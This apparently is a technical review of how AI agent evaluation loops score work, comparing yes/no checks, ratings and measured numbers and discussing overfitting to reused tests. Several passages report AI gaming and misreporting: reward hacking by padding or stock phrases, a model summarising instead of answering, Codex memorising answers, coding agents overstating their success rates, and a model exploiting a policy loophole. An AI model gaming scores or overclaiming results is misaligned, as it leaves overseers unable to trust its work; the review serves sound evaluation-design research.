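The threshold $\beta_k$ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving at least a $k$, and $\alpha$ measures how sharply its ratings respond to quality. From these, Choi and colleagues calculate *marginal reliability*, the share of variation in the estimated qualities that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty. They also measure how much a judge's behaviour changes when its prompt has typos, extra line breaks or synonyms.

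Seven language-model judges rated dialogue on naturalness, coherence and engagingness. Their marginal reliability was mostly between 0.70 and 0.87 on a three-point scale. On a five-point scale it was between 0.90 and 0.95. A seven-point scale gave no consistent further gain, with values from 0.81 to 0.97.

That comparison did not include yes/no scales, but the same benchmark has two yes/no criteria. Reliability was 0.34 to 0.53 for whether a response was understandable, the lowest of all the dialogue criteria, and 0.70 to 0.73 for whether it used the supplied facts. Even correct verdicts could produce low reliability on the first criterion. If nearly every response is understandable, nearly every verdict is yes, and the verdicts are little help in telling which response is better.

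More rating levels let judges separate outputs more finely. More detailed instructions hardly changed marginal reliability, but they generally made judges less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. For GPT-4o judging naturalness, the measure of variation between prompts fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned step by step.

Neither change guarantees validity. When judges rated the visual quality of edited images, their marginal reliability was at least 0.80, but the quality estimates based on their ratings did not rise steadily with human scores. Choi and colleagues call this a validity gap, meaning that the judges may be assessing something other than what people mean by quality.

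### What a cut-off loses

A landing page can address a customer's problem more or less well. Suppose the true level runs from 0 to 5, a page passes at 3 or above, and each judge's impression is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two judges with independent errors would then behave like this:

| True level | Chance of a "yes" | Chance that two judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2% | 96% |
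| 2.5 | 16% | 73% |
| 3.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 84% | 73% |
| 4.0 | 98% | 96% |
| 5.0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

An edit that improves a page from 2.5 to 3.5 raises its chance of passing by 68 percentage points. An edit that improves it from 4 to 5 raises that chance by only 2 percentage points, so the loop would rarely detect the improvement. If the judges gave ratings instead, two judges would differ by about 0.56 on average, whatever the page's quality, and either edit would raise the average rating by one point.

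The cut-off also makes the judges look very consistent on most pages and very inconsistent on borderline ones, although their impressions are equally accurate on both. A designer who tests a yes/no judge only on obviously good and bad pages will therefore overestimate its consistency.

### Doctors with yes/no questions

Physicians also disagree on yes/no questions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

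The physicians agreed 77.5% of the time, but they gave the verdict "met" 77% of the time, so two of them answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. That implies a kappa of roughly 0.37. In another medical study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, clinicians using rating scales had an ICC of 0.43. The tasks and statistics differ, so this comparison doesn't show that ratings work better, but it also doesn't suggest a large advantage for yes/no verdicts.

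HealthBench's model judge, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Its macro-F1 is 0.709 out of 1, while the physicians' agreement with one another ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across medical themes.

Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case. Individual physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians also split more often on middling answers than on clearly good or bad ones, as in the landing-page example. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that their method produces some of this pattern, because it uses the same verdicts to measure both quality and disagreement.

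Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% of cases in which the uncertainty was purely medical, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. They could apparently agree on how well an answer handled an open medical question, but had more trouble when they didn't know enough about the patient. A judge checking whether a statistic on a landing page is true has the same problem without the product information, and rewording the question won't help.

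The wording of the criteria explained only 1.2% of disagreement, but this is weak evidence against precise wording. The analysis covers just 34 criteria, all from a consensus process among physicians, and most call for a value judgement. Comparing them with each other can't show how much agreement would improve if someone replaced a vague criterion with a precise one.

### Rewriting the question

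If two readers have the same opinion of every headline, but one calls a headline compelling from 3 out of 5 and the other from 4, they will answer "Is the headline compelling?" differently for every headline they both rate 3. The yes/no form replaces the disagreement over what a 4 means with a disagreement over where "yes" begins.

A more precise question would be, "Does the headline name a result for the customer and give a number for it?" The two readers would now agree on nearly every headline, but they would be answering a different question, so the check may be less valid. For example, "Payroll done before lunch" might sell very well, but it would fail because it has no number.

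*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* notes that yes/no criteria arise naturally where each item can be verified objectively, as with factual accuracy. Simple comparisons between checklists and ratings are therefore misleading, because the checklists often contain easier questions.

van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, avoided this difficulty by changing the questions and keeping the yes/no form. They started with 21 questions about how fully a scientific paper reports its statistical methods. Five language models answered them for 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder, and the researchers compared the answers with those of human experts.

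Average accuracy ranged from about 10% on one question to nearly 100% on others. The question with the lowest accuracy asked whether the paper included plots of the estimated trends for each statistical model it tested. The language models often answered yes after finding one plot, while the experts required a plot for every statistical model. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so 10% suggests that the language models were answering a different question. They probably did so consistently, since repeated runs on a sample of the data gave stable answers.

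The researchers then split questions that mixed partial and complete reporting. For example, they asked separately whether a paper gave group sizes for its final statistical model and for every model it tested. They also added concrete examples to vague questions and dropped four questions. Fleiss' kappa across the five models and the expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60, and the revised checklist did equally well on papers about two other subjects. Dropping difficult questions raises agreement by itself, so the rewording doesn't explain the whole increase, and the yes/no format explains none of it.

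Closer agreement with the expert on individual verdicts did not always bring closer agreement on total scores, which a loop uses to make decisions. After the revision, GPT-5 mini's kappa with the expert rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the rank correlation between its total scores and the expert's fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The correlation rose for the other four models. With only 38 papers, the fall may be chance, but it is a good reason to check totals as well as individual verdicts.

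Other studies also suggest that wording matters, but their evidence is less clear. *DETECT* (2025), which deals with simplified German texts, reports agreement of 0.75 between reviewers using refined criteria, compared with 0.32 in a different study that used the original ones. In *Autorubric* (2026), agreement between two rounds of labelling was lowest for response length, at 0.506, partly because the line between "just right" and "too brief" was unclear. Lehmann's 150-word limit avoids that ambiguity.

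*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports the largest improvement, on a test built from unsolved biomedical questions. The Spearman correlation between judges was 0.35 when they scored answers on a few abstract dimensions and 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist for each question. The paper attributes the increase to the fixed criteria, which have every judge assess the same things. Judges could mark each criterion as met, partly met or not met, so the checklist wasn't yes/no. The paper measured only agreement between models, so the higher correlation shows better consistency, not necessarily better judgement.

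Most of the benefit of yes/no checks therefore seems to come from precise wording. In *SLR-Eval*, going from three verdicts to two with the same criteria raised kappa by only 0.017, about a tenth of the gain that van der Kuil and colleagues got from revising yes/no questions. The studies differ too much for this ratio to be exact, and going from ten levels to two might help more than going from three to two. But a scale of three to five points, with a clear description of each level, would probably be about as consistent as equally careful yes/no checks, and it would lose less information about qualities that vary by degree.

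## Which is the better target: a yes/no check, a measured number or a rating?

A good target has to separate the candidates that the loop produces, and the easiest way to score higher on it has to be a real improvement to the page. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same page can still be useless to the loop. For example, if every candidate has a number in its headline, a check for a number passes them all, and the agent can't tell from it which page is better.

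A more accurate scorer isn't always a better training target. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer prefers the better of two answers. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the reward model Skywork-27B was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 88.5% for checklist-based scores. Yet training on Skywork's scores made a model worse on two of three instruction-following tests, while training on checklists improved all three.

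### How the three kinds differ

| | Yes/no check | Measured number | Rating by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example for a landing page | Is there a number in the headline? | Loading time | How clear is the page, from 1 to 5? |
| Typical gaming | Stock phrases and half-met requirements | Removing useful images, or memorising test cases | Padding, a confident tone, self-praise |
| Smallest gain it registers | One that crosses the cut-off | Any gain larger than the measurement noise | About one level on a single rating |
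| Noise | High near the cut-off, low elsewhere | Often low, and cheap to reduce by repeating | Depends heavily on how clear the levels are |
| What it leaves out | Degrees of quality, and anything not on the list | Everything except that quantity | Hard to know, because the judge decides what counts |

A measured number removes the judge's errors but not the incentive to game. Codex memorised verse numbers against an exact score, and Prasad and colleagues found that reward hacking went with repeatedly keeping whichever change had the best visible score. A reward-hacking run had logged more kept changes than a comparable honest run about 76% of the time. (This is only an association, since a shortcut that raises the score will itself produce more kept changes.)

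A yes/no check hides how far an output is from the cut-off. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, models each verdict as a hidden score compared with one threshold. If all the scores move proportionally away from that threshold, the bad outputs get worse and the good ones get better, but no verdict changes. For example, an edit could turn pages that almost address the customer's problem into pages that ignore it, without changing the pass rate. Adding a "partly met" grade creates a second threshold, which some of those pages would cross.

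Cole tested this with one judge and seven criteria on mathematics and science problems, artificially stretching the scores on one criterion at a time. All 14 stretches showed up with three grades but none with yes/no verdicts. Detecting them reliably took about a thousand outputs and a test that already had both score distributions, so this wouldn't work as an alarm in a small loop. The statistical model didn't fit a set of health questions.

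A scale with more grades doesn't expose every kind of gaming. If a confident tone raises the marks for clarity, accuracy and persuasiveness in the same proportions as a real improvement would, no scale can distinguish the two. Cole constructed two changes that produced identical tables of grades, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Four searches through real candidates found no exact example, so this failure is possible but hasn't been observed in practice.

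### Training on yes/no verdicts and on finer ones

The most direct comparison of yes/no checks and ratings comes from reinforcement learning. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and science questions. The judge used the same criteria throughout, but in some runs it marked each one true or false and in others it rated each from 0 to 10. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models on four sets of questions.

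| Training judge | Comparisons in which ratings did better | Average advantage of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 of 8 | 0.4 points out of 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 of 8 | 1.1 points out of 100 |

If the two forms were equally good, ratings would still win at least 10 of 16 comparisons by chance about 23% of the time. The result for the stronger judge is more convincing, but the comparisons aren't independent, because each trained model was scored on two of the tests.

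The advantage probably comes from ratings producing fewer ties, since a tie gives GRPO no information about which answer is better. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. Fewer ties would also help under Lehmann's rule, which reverts ties.

GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were a better target than its yes/no verdicts, even though they were less accurate, as measured by how often they matched a panel of three stronger models. Contrary to Lehmann's warning about variability, repeated calls agreed with each other more often on ratings than on yes/no verdicts in seven of eight combinations. Other choices besides the scale also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of asking for an explanation, having the judge give its verdict first and then explain it was best or joint best in 12 of 16 comparisons.

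Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, tested a third verdict with a different purpose. Under yes/no scoring, an answer that omits a required medical fact and an answer that gets it wrong both earn 0, so guessing costs nothing. Their judge instead marked each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). If the model has a probability $p$ of getting a fact right, attempting it earns on average

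$$p \ \text{ with yes/no scoring} \qquad\qquad p - (1-p) = 2p - 1 \ \text{ with three verdicts}$$

At $p = 0.3$, a guess gains 0.3 points on average under the first rule and loses 0.4 under the second. Under the second rule, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is right more than half the time.

One paper compared yes/no scoring with three-verdict scoring by training Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Three verdicts gave a higher average over six medical tests (51.51 against 49.26) but a lower average over three general tests (62.96 against 64.69). The training score was higher with yes/no verdicts, at 0.78 to 0.80 against 0.75, and the paper calls the pattern consistent with reward hacking. That may be right, but the three-verdict score subtracts points for errors, so the same answers would score lower on it anyway.

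Each figure comes from a single training run, which is a serious limitation. In a later step, Zhu and colleagues used comparisons between answers to break ties. This changed the training signal for only 90 of roughly 15,500 groups of answers, yet the score on one instruction-following test rose by 30 points. That is a large effect for such a small change, which suggests that individual runs vary a lot.

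A finer score doesn't always help. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) replaced a yes/no check for an exactly correct answer with a measured number, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the average over five sets of questions was 48.2 with the number and 48.0 with the check. A third grade is useful only if the judge can apply it, and *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes going from three verdicts to two because the judge's use of the middle category didn't match the experts'.

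### Ratings with and without criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* compared five ways of scoring answers in reinforcement learning. Two used ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and one of these compared the answer with a reference answer. Two others used a rubric written for each question. One of them took a weighted sum of yes/no verdicts, and the other gave a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric. The fifth applied the same four yes/no checks to every question, asking whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and helpful.

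The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The overall rating with a rubric did best, beating the plain rating in relative terms by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions. The weighted sum of yes/no verdicts did less well, and the four general checks did worse than both methods that used a rubric for each question. Similarly, one overall score did as well as grouped checks in ProRubric's tests.

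A further experiment shows how much the information given to the judge matters. It trained models on some of HealthBench's own questions and tested them on others, always with a rating from 1 to 10:

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

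The scores differ by 12 points even though every row uses the same scale. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing the scale while keeping the criteria made a difference of about one point. The models and tests were different, but the comparison suggests that a designer should worry about the criteria before the scale. In the same paper, keeping only the criteria labelled essential lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, which is some evidence against cutting a rubric to its most important items.

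We can learn little about gaming from these results because GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers in both training and the final tests, so any false credit could count as improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this judge gave a lot of false credit on medical questions. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence, because whether a multiple-choice answer is correct doesn't depend on the judge, but that gain was much smaller.

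Despite its title, the checklist study doesn't test yes/no verdicts either. Viswanathan and colleagues wrote a list of yes/no questions for each instruction, but their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answered each one with a number from 0 to 100. They averaged 25 such answers to reduce noise and added a program's verdict where a program could check the requirement. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then learned from pairs of answers in which the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. These are some of the results:

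| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Average of 25 ratings, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure how well a model follows instructions, and the last two compare its answers to general requests with another model's. The second and fourth rows use the same judge and the same 0-to-100 scale, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the checklist. For example, when a user asked for a greeting in Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. The program's check gave both answers 100.

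In early runs, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, which the researchers took as a sign of reward hacking. They added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and without excess material, and gave it full weight. They measured only final performance, not how often the model gamed the score.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, compared three training scores on about 10,000 questions with known answers. The first was a program's yes/no check of the final answer. The second was a rating by Qwen3-32B, which compared the model's answer with a reference. The third combined the same judge's yes/no verdicts on facts and reasoning steps, with full marks for getting all the facts right. These are the averages over tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

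| Training score | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| Final answer right or wrong | 42.9 | 52.3 |
| Rating | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Rubric | 43.6 | 53.7 |

All three scores gave large gains, with only small differences between them. For each method, the paper reports the best of several saved versions of the model, which makes a lead of 0.2 or 0.4 points hard to trust. Bi and colleagues explain that the final-answer check often gave every attempt a zero, which left the model nothing to learn from, and that the ratings were noisy. They also write that yes/no scores reduce the risk of reward hacking, but they tested only final performance and did not measure gaming.

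Mahmoud and colleagues measured false credit during training, but none of these comparisons did. Zhang and colleagues' stronger final grader would reject some false credit, but it also used rubrics, so it could miss padding that no criterion forbids. The experiments show which scores produce better models on these tests, but not which scores are hardest to game.

### How large a rise means anything?

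Five checks on five landing pages give 25 verdicts. At a pass rate of 56%, where Lehmann's skill started, 14 of them are passes. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error of a pass rate $p$ from $n$ verdicts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{25}} \approx 0.099$$

or about 10 percentage points. A rise to 64% means two more passes. The new score has its own error too, so the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, and a gain of 8 may easily be chance. An edit that does nothing would gain at least two passes about a third of the time.

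The keep-or-revert rule keeps an edit that gains even one extra pass. A loop that tests both versions on fresh outputs would keep about 44% of edits that have no effect and about 67% of edits that truly raise the pass rate from 56% to 64%. Lehmann's total rise, from 56% to 92%, is more than three standard errors, so it is probably not luck, but the individual steps are much less certain.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 56% to 64%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

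$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.56 \times 0.44 + 0.64 \times 0.36)}{0.08^2} \approx 585 \text{ verdicts}$$

That is 117 outputs with five checks each, instead of five outputs. Verdicts on the same page are probably correlated, because a weak page tends to fail several checks at once. If the correlation were 0.26, the average that *LLM Judges as Raters* found for ratings, the designer would need about 240 outputs.

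Testing both versions on the same products helps, because an easy product then raises both scores. If the edit turns 14% of verdicts from fail to pass and 6% from pass to fail, about 50 outputs per version are enough, again assuming independent verdicts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks, because early changes tend to have large effects. This is reasonable at the beginning, but later, when the remaining gains are small, so few tasks make it hard to tell a real gain from chance.

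A measured number can register smaller gains because it uses the whole size of a change, not just whether the change crosses a line. Suppose a page takes 1,000 milliseconds to load on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Detecting an improvement of 20 milliseconds takes about 98 loads of each version, which a program can do in a few minutes. A yes/no check for loading in under 900 milliseconds would need about 570, because nearly every load fails both before and after the edit. Karpathy's bits per byte has a similar advantage, since it averages over many tokens and tests every version on the same text. (More text doesn't remove the random variation between training runs, though.)

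The measured number closest to the goal may take too long to collect for use in a loop. If 3% of visitors sign up, detecting a rise to 3.3% takes about 53,000 visitors for each version. An overnight loop doesn't have time to collect that much data, so it has to optimise something that is quicker to measure but less closely tied to sales.

### When a fixed check fails a good solution

A check can also reject an output that serves the goal. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on τ2-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks such as booking flights. On one task, the model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got a better result for the customer, but the test marked it as a failure. Anthropic cites this as an example of a model exceeding the limits of a fixed test. Whether the mark was wrong depends on whose goal the score represents, since an airline might well want its test to catch the use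 of loopholes.

Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The grader had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, and some of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive program running the model, it scored 95%. The research organisation METR found tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score but gave credit only for exceeding it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

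If a check wrongly fails a good edit, such as adding the headline "Payroll done before lunch", an agent in a keep-or-revert loop undoes the edit and may never try it again. Failing good work can also encourage gaming, as with the flawed problems in EvilGenie.

A designer can catch many of these errors before the loop starts by writing one output known to be good and confirming that it passes. Anthropic also recommends grading the result rather than the steps that led to it, and letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Testing cases where a behavior is unwanted matters too. For example, if the tests only reward an agent for searching the web when it should, the agent may learn to search for almost everything.

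A judge that gives an overall rating isn't limited to preset criteria, so it is more likely to accept a good headline that nobody anticipated, but it can also accept a bad one that merely sounds impressive. The designer has to decide whether rejecting a good headline or accepting a bad one would be worse.

### Matching the target to the task

A measured number is a good target when a fixed procedure can quickly measure something close to the goal and there is plenty of room for honest improvement. Bits per byte works well for training a small model, and loading time works well if something stops the agent from deleting the images. When only small gains remain, as on the Quran recordings, an exact number rewards the agent for fitting the noise.

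Yes/no checks suit requirements with a real line between acceptable and unacceptable, such as whether the product information supports a statistic. But they stop guiding the loop once nearly everything passes. In ConRub-Med's final run, the share of questions on which all eight answers scored the same rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. By then, 85% of those ties were at full marks.

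Comparing two outputs directly can break such ties, but often doesn't. Zhu and colleagues asked a judge to compare pairs of tied answers in both orders, and it chose the same winner both times in only 120 of about 3,400 pairs. When a page passes every check, the list probably needs a harder criterion.

A rating with three to five clearly described levels is probably better for a quality that varies by degree, such as how well a page addresses a customer's problem. The judge should have the specific criteria, and averaging several ratings helps. Viswanathan and colleagues kept much of their gain with five ratings per question instead of 25, although results on the harder instructions became less consistent.

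Most real tasks mix these kinds of requirement. A landing-page loop could reject any page with an unsupported claim, use a program to check length and banned words, and rank the remaining pages by a three-level rating of how well they address the customer's problem. With only five pages per version, that ranking would still be noisy, so the designer should test fewer edits per night, with more pages for each.

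## What keeps a score meaningful over many rounds?

Testing each edit on more pages makes a single comparison less noisy, but most loops score every edit on the same test cases. An edit that doesn't improve landing pages in general can still happen to suit the 25 products in the test, and the loop will then keep it. After a hundred rounds, the skill may contain many such edits. Scoring it again on the same products won't reveal this, because the skill will still suit those products.

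This is overfitting, and it can happen even if the agent never sees the test cases or their answers. The agent only has to choose its next edit based on earlier results.

### A 63% score on pure noise

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show the effect with simulated data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random numbers as variables and a label set by a coin flip, so no method's true accuracy can exceed 50%.

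The simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in both sets, in the same direction and by at least one standard deviation. About 5% of the variables, or roughly 500, should pass by luck alone. The analyst combined 500 of them into one prediction rule, which was over 63% accurate on the same test set but no better than chance on fresh data.

A rough calculation explains the 63%. The variables that pass have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the label in the test set, so each one alone would predict about 50.6% of the test labels correctly. Adding 500 of them together shifts the prediction towards the right label by an average of $500 \times 0.015 \approx 7.6$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63% of the time.

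The analyst used the test set only for one small check per variable, much as a loop uses its test for one small check per edit. A loop that kept 500 worthless edits this way could show a large gain even if no single edit looked suspicious.

### How much information do the replies contain?

Dwork and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of overfitting. Suppose an agent runs for 100 rounds and learns only whether the loop kept or reverted each edit. Each reply is one bit, so there are $2^{100}$ possible sequences of replies. If the agent's random choices are fixed in advance, each sequence leads to one final version, so the final version comes from a list of at most $2^{100}$ versions that does not depend on which test cases the designer drew.

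For any one version on the list, a standard inequality says that the chance of its score on $n$ independent cases being too high by $\tau$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\tau^2}$, if each case is scored between 0 and 1. Multiplying by the number of versions limits the chance that any of them is overrated by that much. With $k$ bits of replies in total, setting $2^k e^{-2n\tau^2}$ equal to 5% gives

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

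So with 95% confidence, the final score is too high by less than $\tau$. For 10,000 cases and 100 one-bit replies, $\tau$ is about 6 points out of 100. If each reply is instead a ten-bit score, with 1,024 possible values, $\tau$ is about 19 points.

| What happens | 10,000 cases | 1,000 cases | 25 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, tested once | 1.2 points | 3.9 | 24 |
| The best of 100 versions, all written before any test | 1.9 | 6.2 | 39 |
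| 100 rounds of keep or revert, stopping at the 15th edit kept | 4.7 | 15 | 93 |
| 100 rounds of keep or revert | 6.0 | 19 | No limit |
| 100 rounds of ten-bit scores | 19 | 59 | No limit |

The third row is smaller than the fourth because rare replies contain less information. There are far fewer ways to place 15 keeps among 100 rounds than to place any number of them. Dwork and colleagues use this in their SparseValidate algorithm, which stops answering after a set number of positive replies.

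With 25 cases, the bound on overfitting for a full loop exceeds 100 points, so it is uninformative. It is a worst-case limit, and most agents will overfit much less, but a designer with 25 cases can't use the theorem to show that.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for anything binary in an evaluation loop, but it applies to the feedback the agent receives, not the form of the criteria. A loop could measure loading time to the millisecond and tell the agent only "keep" or "revert", or it could use yes/no checks and send back every verdict. Many real loops are closer to the second. Karpathy's agent reads the score after each run, Lehmann's looks at which checks failed most often, and the agents in Askarbekuly and colleagues' first Quran study received the correct answers for every failed recording.

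Detailed feedback is also useful. Langfuse's agent would have had trouble fixing its curly brackets if it had learned only that an edit failed. A designer can keep most of this benefit by using two sets of cases. The agent sees everything about the first set, and the designer uses the second only to check that the improvement carries over.

Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a version's average scores on the visible and hidden sets. If they are close, it reports the visible score, so the agent learns almost nothing new about the hidden set. If they are far apart, it reports the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the designer needs new hidden cases. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the pure-noise experiment. In a second simulation, where 20 of the variables did predict the label, the analyst still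 found a good rule.

All of this covers only sampling error, the difference between a score on these cases and the average score on all such cases. If a judge passes any page that contains "all instructions are followed", it will pass such pages on 10,000 new products too. The hidden score will then accurately estimate the judge's average score, but that average will be useless as a measure of page quality. An incomplete list of criteria causes the same problem.

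### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply the argument to machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit predictions many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their method reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin $\eta$. For a score $S_t$ where higher is better, the reported score is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} S_t \text{, rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } S_t > R_{t-1} + \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

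If the margin is 5 points, the reported score can rise only about 20 times between 0 and 100. Every other reply repeats the old score, so even a million rounds reveal little about the test cases. With 10,000 cases and the best choice of margin, the bound for this method is about 15 points for 100 rounds and 19 points for a million. The bound for one-bit replies is tighter for 100 rounds, at 6 points, but useless for a million.

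The Ladder was tested against a deliberate attack on 4,000 yes/no labels. The attacker submits random guesses for the whole set, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote for each label. If the leaderboard shows exact scores, 1,000 random guesses should be enough to reach an apparent accuracy of about 61%, although the final guesses are worthless on other data. With the Ladder, the attacker can learn only from guesses that set a new record. On average, 1,000 random guesses contain only seven or eight records, and the remaining bias in the experiment was small.

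On data from a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, the Ladder's rankings were almost the same as the ordinary ones. Very little overfitting had occurred there in the first place. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who use a test only to check whether their latest version scores well above the previous best are already following the Ladder without knowing it.

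A keep-or-revert loop comes close to this, except that Lehmann's version accepts any rise at all. Blum and Hardt's practical version sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the two versions on the same cases. If an edit changes the verdict on 5 of Lehmann's 25 checks, that margin is about 9 points, so the edit would need three extra passes instead of one. (The test is a rule of thumb. It corresponds to a significance level of about 15% and makes no correction for repeated use.)

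A margin also makes the loop reject small real improvements. With 2,500 verdicts instead of 25, the margin would fall to about 0.9 points, so a larger test reduces overfitting and lets the loop accept more good edits. Running several loops against one test requires more cases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Ten parallel agents that share their findings would therefore need roughly ten times as many cases.

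### Fresh tests for coding agents

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) studied reused tests with current coding agents. Each agent received a game's description, a way to play it and an empty file, and had to write a program that plays the game without help from a model. The agents designed their own tests and decided when to stop, so this wasn't a strict keep-or-revert loop. Huang and Xiao saved every version and later scored it on a hidden exam. For one game, an unpublished dungeon adventure, the exam had 80 seeds, each producing a different dungeon.

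Agents ended 91 sessions on this game themselves, and in 65 of those they ran no final test on new seeds. Of the agents' 21 final claims about success rates, 18 exceeded the exam result, although their measurements during development were not consistently too high.

Huang and Xiao then changed only the tests. They paused a session partway through and continued it as two copies. One copy kept the test seeds the session had been reusing, and the other received a fresh set of the same kind. The agent couldn't tell which set it had.

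With Claude Fable 5, the copy with fresh seeds produced the better program in all nine pairs that finished. The average gain on the exam was 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 20.1). Three more pairs started but did not finish. Even if all three had gone the other way, nine or more wins in twelve would happen by chance only about 7% of the time.

Two other models showed no clear effect. Claude Opus 5 had mostly reached a perfect score before the pause, so fresh tests could hardly help. Claude Sonnet 5 had much room to improve, but some of its copies never used the tests. The effect therefore seems real but limited to agents that still have room to improve and use the test results.

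Here, fresh tests led to a better program, which goes beyond the theory that a reused test can overstate quality. This may be because an agent stops looking for weaknesses once its program handles the familiar cases.

The saved versions also show that picking a winner and grading it on the same cases can exaggerate its advantage. When the researchers used the exam seeds both to choose and to grade each session's best version, it seemed to beat the submitted version by a median of 0.05 on the exam's utility score. When they chose it on half of the seeds and graded it on the other half, the median advantage fell to 0.01.

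### Dropping criteria at random

Fresh test cases don't help if the agent has learned to exploit the criteria themselves. *Rubric Dropout* varies the criteria during reinforcement learning. At each training step, the method ignores a new random share of each rubric's criteria and scores the answers on the rest, always keeping at least three. It uses the same criteria for all 16 answers to a question so that their scores are comparable.

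The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on rubrics averaging about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the reference judge. Every 20 steps, both judges scored the model on questions and rubrics from outside the training data. Without dropout, the largest model showed the rise and fall described earlier, and its medicine score from the reference judge peaked at 31.2%.

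The table gives the reference judge's average score late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
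| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly convincing because they appear at every model size and reach 7 points. The evidence for the medical gains is much weaker. The largest, 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, comes from one of two runs with the same settings. The other run scored 23.1, no better than without dropout. Nearly every other figure in the table comes from a single run.

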